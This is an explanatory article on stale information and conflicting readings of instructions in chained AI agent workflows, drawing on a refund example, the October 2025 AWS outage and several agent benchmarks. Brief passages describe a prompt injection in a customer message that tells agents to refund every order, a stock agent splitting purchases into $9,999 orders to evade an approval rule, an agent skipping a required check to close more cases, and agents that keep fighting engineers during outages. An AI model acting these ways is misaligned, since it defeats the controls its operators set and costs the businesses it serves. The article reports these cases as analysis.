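# Stale Information and Conflicting Readings of Instructions in Chained AI Workflows

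## Chained workflows, stale information and divergent readings

A chained AI workflow is a series of steps in which the output of one automated agent or program becomes the input of the next. For example, a shop might use one to answer a complaint and pay a refund. Such a chain can produce a wrong result even when every step is reasonable. One cause is stale information, which was correct when an agent read it or wrote it down but no longer is. Another is divergent readings, where two agents interpret the same instruction or term differently.

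Both problems predate AI. Engineers had a name for timing faults by the 1950s, and office workers have long interpreted the same instructions differently. Language models change the setting because they act quickly on free text, often with no person reading what passes between them.

### Agents, tools and context

An agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions through tools. Most new agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model itself only produces text, but it can call tools, which are ordinary software for tasks such as looking up an order or sending a payment. The surrounding program runs the call, gives the model the result, and lets it choose the next action. *Building effective agents*, a guide first published in December 2024 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives customer support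 as a natural use. Some tools fetch a customer's data and order history, and others issue refunds or update tickets.

The guide reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps, and "workflow" for systems in which code fixes the steps in advance. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, counting a system as an agent only if it has a repeating loop of planning, acting and observing. The distinction matters less for stale information and divergent readings, since a fixed script can pass on an outdated figure as easily as a model can. "Chained workflow" here therefore covers both kinds of system and mixtures of them.

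A model works from its context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines this as the set of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) given to the model when it produces output. In practice, the context holds the instructions, the messages so far, any documents, and the results of earlier tool calls. The model's only other source of facts about the case is what it learned in training.

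The context is also a copy of information that may have changed since it was retrieved. If a tool returned "not shipped" at ten o'clock, that result is still in the context at five past, even if the order has since shipped. The context won't reflect the change until another call adds a newer result, and nothing in the text marks the old one as expired.

### How agents pass work on

A handoff is the point where one agent passes work, a message or a record to another. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, from the documentation for its agent-building software, uses the example of a support app in which a first agent sorts requests and specialists handle bookings, refunds or common questions. The first agent passes control of the conversation to the refund agent by calling a tool named transfer_to_refund_agent. By default, the refund agent receives the whole conversation history. A developer can add a filter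 that trims the history, or have the model attach a small structured note with, for example, the reason "duplicate_charge" and the priority "high".

Passing on the full history guards against lost detail but not against stale information. The history can include old lookup results, which look the same as fresh ones unless someone has timestamped them.

OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes how a manager agent can keep control of the conversation instead of handing it over, calling the specialists as tools and receiving their results. Choices like this produce a few common arrangements, and old or ambiguous information takes a different route through each.

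The simplest chained workflow is the pipeline, in which agents work one after another. *Developer's guide to multi-agent patterns in ADK* (Saboo, 2025) gives an example using Google's Agent Development Kit. One agent turns a PDF into text, a second extracts the structured data, and a third writes a summary. Each saves its output under a name in a shared store, where the next agent reads it. A late step in a long pipeline may therefore be using information that an early step read much earlier.

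In another arrangement, a lead agent splits up the task, delegates the parts to subagents and combines their results. According to Anthropic, a subagent may work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000. The summary is meant to save the lead agent tokens, but it also means the lead agent doesn't see the material behind the conclusion. For example, a subagent can report "order not shipped" without the time of the lookup, or "recent orders refunded" without the dates it counted as recent.

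Agents can also work in parallel and share a record. Saboo describes a code review in which agents check security, style and performance at the same time, and warns that each should write under its own name because they all share one store. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* covers an experimental feature of the company's coding tool, in which several agents, each with its own context, exchange messages and take jobs from a common task list. The software uses file locking so that two agents cannot claim the same job.

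Most companies have not gone far with chained AI workflows. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups for their 2026 report, and they describe mostly simple handoffs, often with one agent active at a time and the original context passed on in full. Systems of agents designed to coordinate were still rare, with coding tools the main exception. But separate agents inside one organisation could already interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases, so a chain can form without anyone designing it.

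### A refund that goes wrong

Suppose an online shop lets customers cancel for a full refund until their order ships. A customer asks to cancel an $80 order. At 10:00 a support agent looks up the order, finds that it has not shipped, and hands the case to a refund agent. At 10:02 the warehouse ships the parcel. At 10:05 the refund agent cancels the order and refunds the $80, so the customer gets both the goods and the money.

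A few terms make it easier to see what happened. The state is the set of facts that hold in the outside world, or in a shared record, at a given moment. An agent that reads copies part of the state into its context, and an agent that writes changes the state. Many databases also give each record a version number that goes up with every write, so that a program holding a copy can find out whether the record has changed since. If the order stood at version 7 that morning, the case runs like this:

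| Time | Event | Order record after the event | Shipping status in the agents' contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Support agent reads the order | Version 7: paid, not shipped | Not shipped |
| 10:02 | Warehouse ships the parcel | Version 8: paid, shipped | Not shipped |
| 10:05 | Refund agent cancels and pays | Version 9: refunded, cancelled, shipped | Not shipped |

The last column never changes. The five minutes between the reading and the action on it are the check-to-act gap, and the information was stale for the last three of them. (A longer gap leaves more time for a change.)

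A reviewer who saw only what the agent had at the time would have approved each step. The support agent reported the record accurately. The warehouse had an open, paid order and no notice of a cancellation. The refund agent had a customer's request, a rule that allowed the refund, and another agent's report that the condition was met. The chain failed because it relied on an unstated assumption that a fact from 10:00 would still hold at 10:05.

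A second check before paying would have caught the problem in this case, but the refund agent had no instruction to make one. Even a second check at 10:04 would leave a one-minute gap before the payment. To close the gap, the check and the payment have to be a single operation that no other write can interrupt.

The case is also a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of several simultaneous processes happens to act first. If the refund agent had cancelled the order at 10:01, the warehouse would have seen the cancellation and correctly kept the parcel, without any change to either process or its instructions.

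A race can also destroy information. Suppose two agents read a customer's store credit balance of $20 at the same moment. One adds $10 and writes $30. The other then adds $5 to its own copy and writes $25, overwriting the first agent's addition. The balance should be $35. Using separate names for each agent's output and locks on the task list can prevent such collisions. These measures would not have prevented the shop's $80 loss, because the warehouse and the refund agent changed different parts of the record without erasing each other's work.

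### "Refund recent orders"

Agents can also conflict when their information is current, if they read an instruction differently. For example, on 10 June, after a pricing mistake, a manager tells both the support agent and the refund agent to "refund recent orders". The support agent takes "recent" to mean the last 30 days and promises a customer a refund for an order from 20 May. The refund agent takes it to mean the current billing period, which began on 1 June, so it does not pay the promised refund.

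Both readings are plausible, since thirty days is a familiar window for returns and people who work with invoices are used to thinking in billing periods. If the two agents' readings had been swapped, the shop would have paid for orders that the support agent had just told customers were too old. Checking the order again would not help in either case, because its date would still be 20 May. The agents need a decision that the manager either never made or did not write down.

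*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical case with higher stakes. During a city power cut, an agent that monitors the grid reports that a substation is "stable". To engineers, this means the substation is no longer about to fail but is too fragile for a full load. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents they can use power as normal. Thousands of appliances come on at once and cause a second, worse blackout.

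Having agents fill in forms instead of writing free text helps when a detail is missing, because an empty field is easy to spot. Forms help less when a word has two meanings. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues use the term "semantic divergence" for when agents from different organisations share a vocabulary but not its meanings. They point out that a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things to sender and receiver even when both use the same form.

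### Faults that look similar

Several other faults can produce the same double loss for the shop, and they call for different remedies.

Language models sometimes invent facts. If the support agent had written "not shipped" without looking up the order, the refund agent would have received the same message. Stale information differs from an invention because it was true when the agent looked it up. A simple misreading should be grouped with inventions. In another hypothetical case in the 2025 report, Reid and colleagues describe a forecasting agent that misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K", after which the purchasing, production and transport agents all plan for ten times the real demand. The error spreads down the chain much as a stale fact would, but checking for recent changes would not catch it, because 105,000 was never the right number.

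The line between invented details and divergent readings is less clear. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that receives a request for a flight to Sydney with no departure airport or cabin class. It assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually right, but the traveller is actually a contractor, and the agent books business class from the wrong city. This could be called a reading of an incomplete request or an invented detail, but the practical point either way is that the agent filled a gap without asking.

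Divergent readings differ from injected instructions, which someone with no authority over the system plants where an agent will read them. For example, a line in a customer's message might tell any AI agent to refund every order on the account. Reid and colleagues describe how such text can spread, with each agent that obeys it passing it on to the next. When readings diverge, the instruction is genuine and both agents are trying to carry it out. An attacker can still exploit a weakness that arose by accident. A customer who had noticed the shop's five-minute delay could time a cancellation for just before the van leaves. Security researchers have long studied this kind of flaw under the name "time-of-check to time-of-use".

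Neither fault requires an agent with a goal of its own. The 2025 report describes a hypothetical company that gives a stock agent and a cash-flow agent opposing targets. When the cash-flow agent demands approval for any order above $10,000, the stock agent splits its purchases into orders of $9,999. A more extreme case is an agent that deceives people for an aim that nobody gave it. Reid and colleagues mostly set this possibility aside in 2025 because they considered unreliability the larger practical risk for most organisations at the time. In the refund case, no agent evades a rule or hides anything, but the outcome would have been identical if the refund agent had skipped a required second lookup to close more cases per hour. To tell these faults apart, an investigator needs the trace, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results.

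### When the two faults mix

Instructions have versions and can go stale like any other record. Suppose version 3 of the shop's refund policy defines "recent" as the last 30 days, and on 5 June version 4 changes this to the current billing period. The support agent loaded its instructions before the change and still has version 3 in its context. The refund agent started later, with version 4. They again disagree about the order from 20 May, although both definitions are clear and each agent followed its own correctly. To the customer, this looks the same as the earlier disagreement over a vague word. The support agent needs the current version of the policy. A better definition of "recent" would not help, because the agent would not receive it.

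The opposite confusion can also occur. Suppose the warehouse counts a parcel as shipped only when the carrier collects it, while the support agent takes "not shipped" to mean that staff can still pull the parcel back. Between packing and collection, the parcel is still listed as "not shipped", but staff can no longer pull it back. A refund agent could check the order one second before paying, find an up-to-date "not shipped", and still issue a refund for a parcel that nobody can stop.

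## When the world changes between the check and the action

In the refund case, five minutes passed between the support agent's lookup and the refund agent's payment. Every action an agent takes involves a smaller gap of this kind, even when the agent works alone. The agent observes the state through a tool call or a screenshot, the model reasons about the result and chooses an action, and the surrounding program carries it out. The state can change at any point during this process.

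*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) separates four moments that a single delay figure combines: when something changes, when the agent can see the change, when its decision becomes final, and when the action arrives. The same five-second delay can cause different failures depending on when the change happens. If the order ships while the model is still reasoning, the agent fails to use newer information that is available. If the order ships after the agent has sent the payment request but before the payment system handles it, the decision was right when the agent made it, and another check by the agent would not have helped. A change can also occur and be reversed between two checks, or the action can arrive after a deadline.

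In November 2026, Chen and Wang tested this with Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-27B, which had to click on a balloon drifting across a screen at 8 pixels per second. The model hit the balloon in all 100 trials when the screen waited for it, but missed in all 100 when the balloon kept moving, even though its clicks met the deadline. Chen and Wang then had the program replace each click's coordinates with the balloon's latest position just before sending it. The model took as long as before, but every click hit. This is a toy task built to expose the fault, but it separates the effect of old information from the effect of a slow agent.

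### Why language models widen the gap

A conventional program can read a value and act on it in a fraction of a millisecond, while a language model needs seconds. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks and found an average of 6.51 seconds between a screenshot and the action based on it (range 3.18 to 13.23 seconds). Ten tasks is a small sample, and Anthropic has since released newer models, but the delay has not gone away. In one of Chen and Wang's tests, Qwen3.8-27B took 5.3 seconds to respond to a notification that vanished after four.

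Tool calls lengthen the gap between the check and the action. An agent that looks up an order, then the refund policy, then the customer's history is acting on an order status it read before the other two lookups. In a chained workflow, the gap starts at the first agent's lookup and includes the handoff, any time in a queue, and the next agent's reasoning. If a person has to approve the payment, it also includes the wait for their approval.

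Databases have long been able to combine a check and a write in one operation that nothing else can interrupt. An agent can't easily do the same, because part of its check is the model's own reasoning, which happens outside the database. Keeping the order locked while the model thinks would hold up the warehouse for seconds at a time. On the web, the agent usually has nothing to lock. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a browser treats an agent as one more source of clicks and has no standard way to freeze a page while the agent decides.

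Older defences also assume that a program follows a known path. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) observes that an agent makes a new plan for each request, so a programmer cannot find every risky sequence of calls by reading the code.

### How likely is a change?

A simple model gives a sense of scale. Suppose that relevant changes arrive at random at an average rate λ, and that the gap lasts for a time τ. Cut the gap into n short slices. Each slice has a chance of about λτ/n of containing a change, so the chance that none of them does is about (1 − λτ/n)^n. As the slices get thinner this approaches e^(−λτ), which leaves the chance of at least one change as:

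P = 1 − e^(−λτ)

With one relevant change every ten minutes on average and a gap of 30 seconds, λτ is 30/600, or 0.05, and P is about 4.9%. At the same rate of change, other gaps give:

| Gap | Chance of at least one relevant change |
|---|---|
| 6.5 seconds | 1.1% |
| 30 seconds | 4.9% |
| 5 minutes | 39% |
| 1 hour | 99.8% |

While the gap between the check and the action is short, the chance that something changes in between is almost proportional to the gap's length, so halving the gap nearly halves the risk. Once the gap reaches an hour, the agent should assume that something has changed.

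The model assumes that changes happen at a steady rate and independently of one another, but real changes often cluster. If the shop's parcels all leave with a van at four o'clock, a 30-second gap at noon carries no risk, while one that spans the van's departure is certain to contain the change. The model also assumes that the length of the gap is unrelated to the rate of change, and that nobody is timing changes to fall inside it. P is the chance of a change, not of harm, since a later check may still stop the action.

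The hardest part in practice is probably deciding which changes count. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash on 100 desktop tasks. The screen changed noticeably between screenshot and action in 17.4% of steps. But when the agent acted on a particular spot, the area around it had changed only 1.2% of the time. Setting λ by counting all screen changes would have overstated the risk to the click more than tenfold.

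However, 1.2% may understate how often something important changes, because comparing the pixels around a button will not reveal a new price elsewhere on the page. The figure also comes from fairly static desktop software. Su and colleagues tested web pages that keep changing, with the safeguard against changed targets switched off, and found that the target had changed before 15.9% of these actions.

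### The AWS outage of October 2025

On the night of 19–20 October 2025, a failure of this kind disrupted a large part of the internet. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies, and its DynamoDB database service became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region. *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, reports that the disruption lasted more than 15 hours and affected services including Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat.

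AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the software that manages DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. One program, the DNS Planner, monitors the load balancers, which spread incoming requests over many servers, and regularly writes a new plan for distributing the traffic. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, run independently in separate locations. Each picks up the latest plan, checks once that it is newer than the one in force, and then applies it to DynamoDB's endpoints (the names customers' software connects to) one at a time.

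That night, one Enactor met unusually long delays and had to keep retrying. AWS did not publish the plans' numbers, so the ones here are only for illustration:

| Step | Event | Plan in force at the main endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The slow Enactor checks that plan 100 is newer than the current plan, and it is | 99 |
| 2 | The slow Enactor gets held up while the Planner writes plans 101 to 110 | 99 |
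| 3 | A faster Enactor applies plan 110 to every endpoint | 110 |
| 4 | The slow Enactor reaches the main endpoint and applies plan 100 | 100 |
| 5 | The faster Enactor's clean-up deletes plan 100 as long out of date | None |

The check in step 1 was meant to prevent what happened in step 4, but its result was stale by then. The clean-up then followed a sensible rule by deleting plans much older than the one its Enactor had just applied. Because the old plan was now live, deleting it removed every numerical address for the main endpoint. The deletion also left every Enactor unable to apply a newer plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

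The failure began at 11:48 PM Pacific time. Engineers identified the DNS problem by 12:38 AM and restored the records by 2:25 AM, but the outage had already affected other systems. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, keeps a lease on each physical machine and renews it through a process that depends on DynamoDB. During the outage those leases began to expire, and EC2 would not start new servers on a machine without one. When DynamoDB came back, so many machines needed new leases that attempts to issue them timed out and went back into the queue. The lease manager made no progress until engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting parts of the manager at 4:14 AM.

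New servers were starting again by 5:28 AM, but a backlog in another system left many of them without a working network connection. The load balancers' health checks began testing these servers too early, failed them, and passed them once the network settings arrived. Healthy capacity repeatedly dropped out of service and came back. The extra load slowed the health checks, which triggered the automatic removal of more capacity. Engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 AM, and the event ended at 2:20 PM. AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition.

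### What carries over to agents

The outage has the same structure as the shop case. A program checked a condition and, after a delay, acted as though the condition still held. The Planner and Enactors are conventional programs that follow fixed rules, not language models, so the outage is not evidence of how often AI agents fail.

The outage also violates the formula's assumption that λ and τ are independent. According to AWS, an Enactor can be delayed when another Enactor is updating the same endpoint. More updates can therefore both make a plan go out of date sooner (higher λ) and lengthen the gap before it takes effect (higher τ). An average gap measured on quiet days will then understate the risk on a busy one. Agents that share a workflow would probably have the same problem, since a rush of orders brings both more changes and longer queues.

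The problem occurred even though each Enactor made its updates in transactions, which either go through completely or not at all. According to an automatic transcript of a later talk by Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, posted by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, every transaction confirmed that the Enactor still held the lock for that endpoint. But the transactions did not recheck the age of the plan, which the Enactor had checked only at the start. A tool for agents could easily repeat this mistake, for example by confirming at the moment of payment that the refund agent has permission to pay, but not that the parcel is still in the warehouse.

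Fixed rules made it possible to study the race afterwards. In *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, Younas (2025) built a simplified version of it from Amazon's account and some assumptions of his own. A model checker is a program that works through the possible orders of events in a design. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) translated that version into another modelling language and added that the defect only triggered the failure, which deeper weaknesses made much worse. The same method could cover an agent's tools and locks, but it is much harder to list in advance everything the agent might do with them.

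Some engineers want agents to respond to outages like this one. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, argues in the blog post *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (August 2026) that putting agents on call amounts to using them as automation for a control system, because operations work consists of taking actions to keep a system healthy. He expects agents to fix many incidents, but he worries about those they can't fix and make worse before any person gets involved. People then have to make sense of both the original fault and the agents' attempted repairs. He also imagines engineers fighting agents that keep trying to fix the problem.

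This is a forecast, and Hochstein supports it with a security incident in which agents pursued their goals in unexpected ways, rather than with a failed repair. The AWS outage is a mild precedent, since engineers had to switch off automation that was removing healthy capacity. An outage is also a bad time to rely on an old reading, because the system's state changes quickly and several people and programs may be trying to repair it at once.

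### Gaps in everyday agent tasks

Few studies have examined this flaw in language-model agents so far. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, lists only two, *Mind the Gap* (August 2025) and *Atomicity for Agents* (March 2026).

Lilienthal and Hong started from AgentDojo, an existing set of 97 tasks in which an agent handles banking, Slack messages, travel and office work. They removed tasks designed to test injected instructions and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They called the result TOCTOU-Bench, short for "time-of-check to time-of-use". Then they searched each task's correct sequence of calls by hand for an early call that reads something and a later one that assumes it has not changed. They found such a pair in 56 of the 66 tasks, or 85%.

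The 85% figure measures how often something could go wrong if the data changed at the wrong moment, not how often agents failed. In many cases, the consequences would be minor. For example, one task asks the agent to find the Slack channel where Alice asked about a coffee mug and reply that the mug is in the meeting room.

They tried three defences, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have long since replaced:

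- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences cut the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. The requests were already quite explicit, which left the agent little room to plan differently.
- A monitor compared the agent's calls with a list of risky pairs that GPT-4o had drawn up from the tools' descriptions. It caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those that the agent produced.
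- Fusing two risky calls into one tool cut the average time between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in the Slack tasks.

With all three in place, the share of completed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. This is hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. The 12% may cover only what the monitor caught, since 14% of 55 is about 8 runs, or 12% of 66. This explanation is not in the paper, but if it is right, both figures leave out most of the vulnerable runs.

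The fused tools also don't ensure that the agent's decision is based on current information. In the coffee-mug example, the agent lists the channels, reads their messages and decides where to reply. After that, the monitor swaps the reply for a fused tool that lists the channels again and posts at once. The gap between those two calls is tiny, but the agent chose the channel from messages it had read earlier. For the shop, a fused tool would have to look up the order again and refuse to pay if the new lookup showed that the parcel had gone.

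### Browser agents on changing pages

Jiang and colleagues tested agents on web pages that changed while the agents worked. They built nine test pages and added five tasks on real websites, including eBay, Yahoo Finance and Google Sheets. On some pages the layout changed, for example when a subscription box appeared where a link had been. On others the data changed, as when a ticket's price rose from $500 to $700 after the user had set a limit of $600. The rest involved something that expired, such as a one-time password.

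All ten open-source agents tested failed on at least some of the 14 tasks, and seven failed on all of them. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, passed the five tasks in which the layout changed and failed the remaining nine. These three identify a button by its element in the page's code, so they can still click it if it moves, and if it disappears the click usually just fails. Agents that click on screen coordinates hit whatever is now at that position. However, identifying the button in the code doesn't help if the price changes while the "buy" button stays the same.

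These failure rates apply only once a change has occurred, because the test pages set P in the formula close to 1. Some of the tasks were also strict. For example, an agent failed if it reported a Bitcoin price that had since changed, though most users would forgive a price that was only a few seconds old.

Jiang and colleagues tested a defence in which the browser recorded changes to the page while the agent was thinking. Just before acting, the program checked this record and, if it found a relevant change, cancelled the action and alerted the user. They tried this on one agent, a sample application from OpenAI, and its failure rate fell from 100% to zero over ten runs of each task. The defence added less than 0.05 seconds per step. Telling the agent in its instructions to watch for page updates made no measurable difference, as one would expect if the model has no new information when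 it acts.

The check and the click are still two operations, about 0.13 seconds apart. When the researchers timed page changes to hit that gap, they succeeded in 2 of 1,000 attempts with one approach and 3 of 1,000 with another, so the defence works well against the fault they measured. However, they did not report how often agents finished their tasks, and they acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can cause false alarms. The monitor also tracks only the page, so it cannot detect that the last ticket has sold until the page updates.

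Xu's defence compares a fresh screenshot with the old one before each click and cancels the click if they differ too much. It raised no false alarms in 30 trials on a quiet desktop, but it missed 44 of 45 changes that left no visible trace. Su and colleagues tried their own version on 49 web tasks with constantly changing pages. The success rate fell from 39.5% to 33.3% with MiMo-V2.6-Flash and from 34.7% to 32.0% with Qwen3.8-27B. Results varied by several points between runs, so the overall drop is uncertain. MiMo's drop was larger on live dashboards, from 70.4% to 51.9%. Su and colleagues say this is because the check can't tell a routine refresh from a change that matters.

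### When looking again takes too long

An agent that cancels an action has to look and decide again, which opens a new gap as long as the old one. Under the simple model, each attempt has a probability of e^(−λτ) of finishing before anything relevant changes, so the agent needs e^(λτ) attempts on average. With a 30-second gap and one change every ten minutes, that is 1.05 attempts, so retrying adds little time. With one change every ten seconds, the agent needs about 20 attempts, or ten minutes, to make one click. If a password always expires before the agent can type it, the agent may never finish.

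Chen and Wang measured this cost directly. They compared three responses to a change: going ahead with the original action, running the model again, and replacing only the outdated detail, such as the position of a click or the digits of a code. The table gives successes out of 100 trials with Qwen3.8-27B:

| What changes | Original action | Run the model again | Replace the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
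| Balloon moves at 1 pixel per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon moves at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon moves at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

When the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, running the model again to check made things worse. The original click would still have hit, but the second run took so long that the balloon moved out of reach. Running the model again worked well when the world changed once and then stayed the same, as when a parcel ships.

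Replacing the detail took about a thousandth of a second, but Chen and Wang had to write a separate update method for each kind of task. Replacement also works only if the action is still right. In another of their tasks, a trading signal reversed while the model was thinking, and updating a detail could not correct the original decision. The shop's refund is a similar case, because the agent needs to decide again once the parcel has left. To catch changes after that new decision, the payment system needs a commit guard, which can block the payment at the moment it takes effect.

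## When memories and documents are out of date

With stored text, months or years can pass between checking a fact and acting on it. Many agents save notes for later conversations, and many look things up in policies, manuals or wikis that people wrote long ago. In a chained workflow, the agent that uses a note often isn't the one that wrote it, so it may not know how old the note is.

Suppose each customer's delivery instructions change once every two years on average. Six months after an agent saves them, λτ is 0.25, and the formula P = 1 − e^(−λτ) gives a roughly 22% chance that they have changed. Out of 1,000 saved instructions, about 220 would be out of date, and they would look just like the other 780.

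### Why searches return old text

A model can't take in all of a company's documents for every request, so most systems search for relevant passages first. A common method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Software splits the documents into passages and computes an embedding for each. When a request arrives, the software computes its embedding too, scores every passage by its similarity to the request, and copies the best few into the agent's context. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, treated as arrows:

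similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the embedding of the request and d is the embedding of the passage. The formula has no term for the date, so when the shop publishes version 4 of its refund policy, version 3 keeps its score, and a search can return either version or both.

A developer can make the search prefer newer text, but a document's date is only a rough guide to its accuracy. A page whose instructions stopped working two years ago may have yesterday's date because someone fixed a typo. A ten-year-old page about the company's founding is probably still right.

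Removing outdated text would work better, but the software first has to recognise that something newer replaces it. That is easy with a database field, where a new address overwrites the old one, but notes in ordinary language tend to pile up. For example, "I retired last week" makes "Deliver to my office" a bad instruction, even though the two notes have almost no words in common and neither mentions the other.

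### Changes that nobody announces

A user tells an assistant that they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, the user mentions breaking a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but an assistant planning next week's commute should not suggest the bike.

Chao, Bai and colleagues built a test from cases like this one in *STALE* (May 2026). In each case, a later message, combined with general knowledge, rules out something that an earlier message supported, but no message explicitly states that the earlier fact has changed. In a direct conflict, both messages concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later talks about setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a propagated conflict, a change in one fact undermines another, as the broken leg does with the cycling.

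A language model wrote the pairs of messages, and another model rejected pairs that were too obvious or did not really conflict. Human experts then reviewed and edited the results. The researchers turned each message into a longer conversation and placed both among unrelated ones, for a total history of up to 150,000 tokens. They ended up with 400 scenarios on more than 100 everyday topics. For each scenario they wrote three queries, or 1,200 in all:

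- A plain question asks about the old fact, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- A query with an outdated premise takes the old fact for granted, such as a request for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
- An ordinary request mentions neither the old fact nor the new one, such as a request for a commute plan for the week.

The best existing model, Google's Gemini-3.1-pro, got 55.2% right overall. Qwen3.5-27B reached 31.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 only 15.7%. The table shows how much the form of the query mattered. Its last two rows are for CUPMEM, a memory system that Chao and colleagues built as a possible remedy.

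| System | Type of conflict | Plain question | Outdated premise | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | Direct | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | Propagated | 69% | 14% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Direct | 76% | 4% | 39% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Propagated | 42% | 3.5% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Direct | 30% | 0% | 11% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Propagated | 9.5% | 0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | Direct | 91% | 78% | 32% |
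| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | Propagated | 89% | 75% | 43% |

When someone asked about the old fact directly, Gemini-3.1-pro nearly always recognised a direct conflict but missed almost a third of the propagated ones. When the query assumed the old fact was still true, the model usually went along with it. This is probably the most worrying result for chained workflows, because handoffs often contain such assumptions. The message "the order has not shipped, so please refund it" takes a fact for granted just as the request for a maintenance plan did. Chao and colleagues tested requests from users, not messages between agents, so it is only a guess that agents would defer to each other as readily.

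Some of the failures may be less serious than the scores suggest. In one propagated conflict, a user who had got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The model is expected to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but a careful person might wonder whether the user was on holiday. The grader and the top scorer were both Gemini models, which could have biased the grades, although they matched human judgments 95.8% of the time. The models tested are also at least several months old, and their scores vary so much that it is hard to predict from them how newer models would do.

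### Finding the new fact is not enough

Chao and colleagues tested five existing memory systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini. LightMem did best, at 17.8%. The other four did slightly worse than the same model with no memory system, which scored 8.7%.

For plain questions, LightMem's search found the new information 77.5% of the time, but the final answer was wrong in 56.1% of those cases. The old information ranked first in 88.2% of searches, and the new information ranked first in only 5.2%.

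The wording of the questions explains part of that difference. A question about whether the user still cycles matches a note about cycling better than one about a broken leg. When the request mentioned neither fact, the old information ranked first only 25.5% of the time and the new information 20.2%. But even then, LightMem failed in 78.6% of the cases where it had found the new information, so better ranking would not have been enough.

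LightMem could have fixed the problem earlier, when the new message arrived. It looked up the three most similar notes, and the outdated one was among them in 60.5% of cases. It marked only 3.3% of those outdated notes as needing an update. Together, these figures mean that the old note stayed unchanged in roughly 98% of cases.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) showed in October, in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, that leaving an old note in place can do real damage. They used an existing test of numbered statements, in which a higher number means a newer fact. Many of the facts are deliberately false. For instance, one statement correctly names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, but a later one names Thomas Kyd, so Kyd is the right answer within the test.

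The researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B the same 74 questions, each with four numbered statements, and told them that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones. When the models saw the newest relevant statement and three unrelated ones, both answered every question correctly. When the outdated statement took the place of one of the unrelated ones, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors, 41 by the smaller model and nine by the larger, the model gave the outdated answer.

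In a separate test with 100 questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy also fell, from 45% to 32%, when Poikarayil and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved text from 64 tokens to 512. The newest statement was in the retrieved text every time. A developer who responds to missing facts by retrieving more text may therefore make outdated answers more common.

The experiment can't separate the effect of an old fact from the effect of a familiar one. Beaumarchais really did write *The Marriage of Figaro*, so the models may have picked his name because they learned it in training. A shop's outdated return address would not have that advantage. Both models are also small and come from the same developer, and the larger one was much harder to mislead. Still, the comparison shows that a model can be given the correct fact and a clear rule for choosing it, yet answer with the old one.

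### Retiring old notes

When new information arrives, CUPMEM identifies what may have changed, then searches for saved notes that the change could affect, including notes on other subjects. For example, if the user moves house, it checks notes about their commute. A language model then decides whether to keep each note, mark it as outdated, replace it, or record that the current answer is unknown. The system answers later requests using only active notes and rejects premises based on outdated ones.

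CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, well above that of Gemini-3.1-pro, a much stronger model. Most of the gain came on plain questions and outdated premises. On ordinary requests, CUPMEM scored 32% for direct conflicts and 43% for propagated ones, compared with 71% and 55% for Gemini-3.1-pro. An outdated premise gives the system something to reject, but a model asked for a commute plan has to think of the broken leg unprompted. A stronger model might do better on such requests. Chao and colleagues designed both the test and the remedy, though they fixed CUPMEM's categories before testing and drew them up separately from the test's topics.

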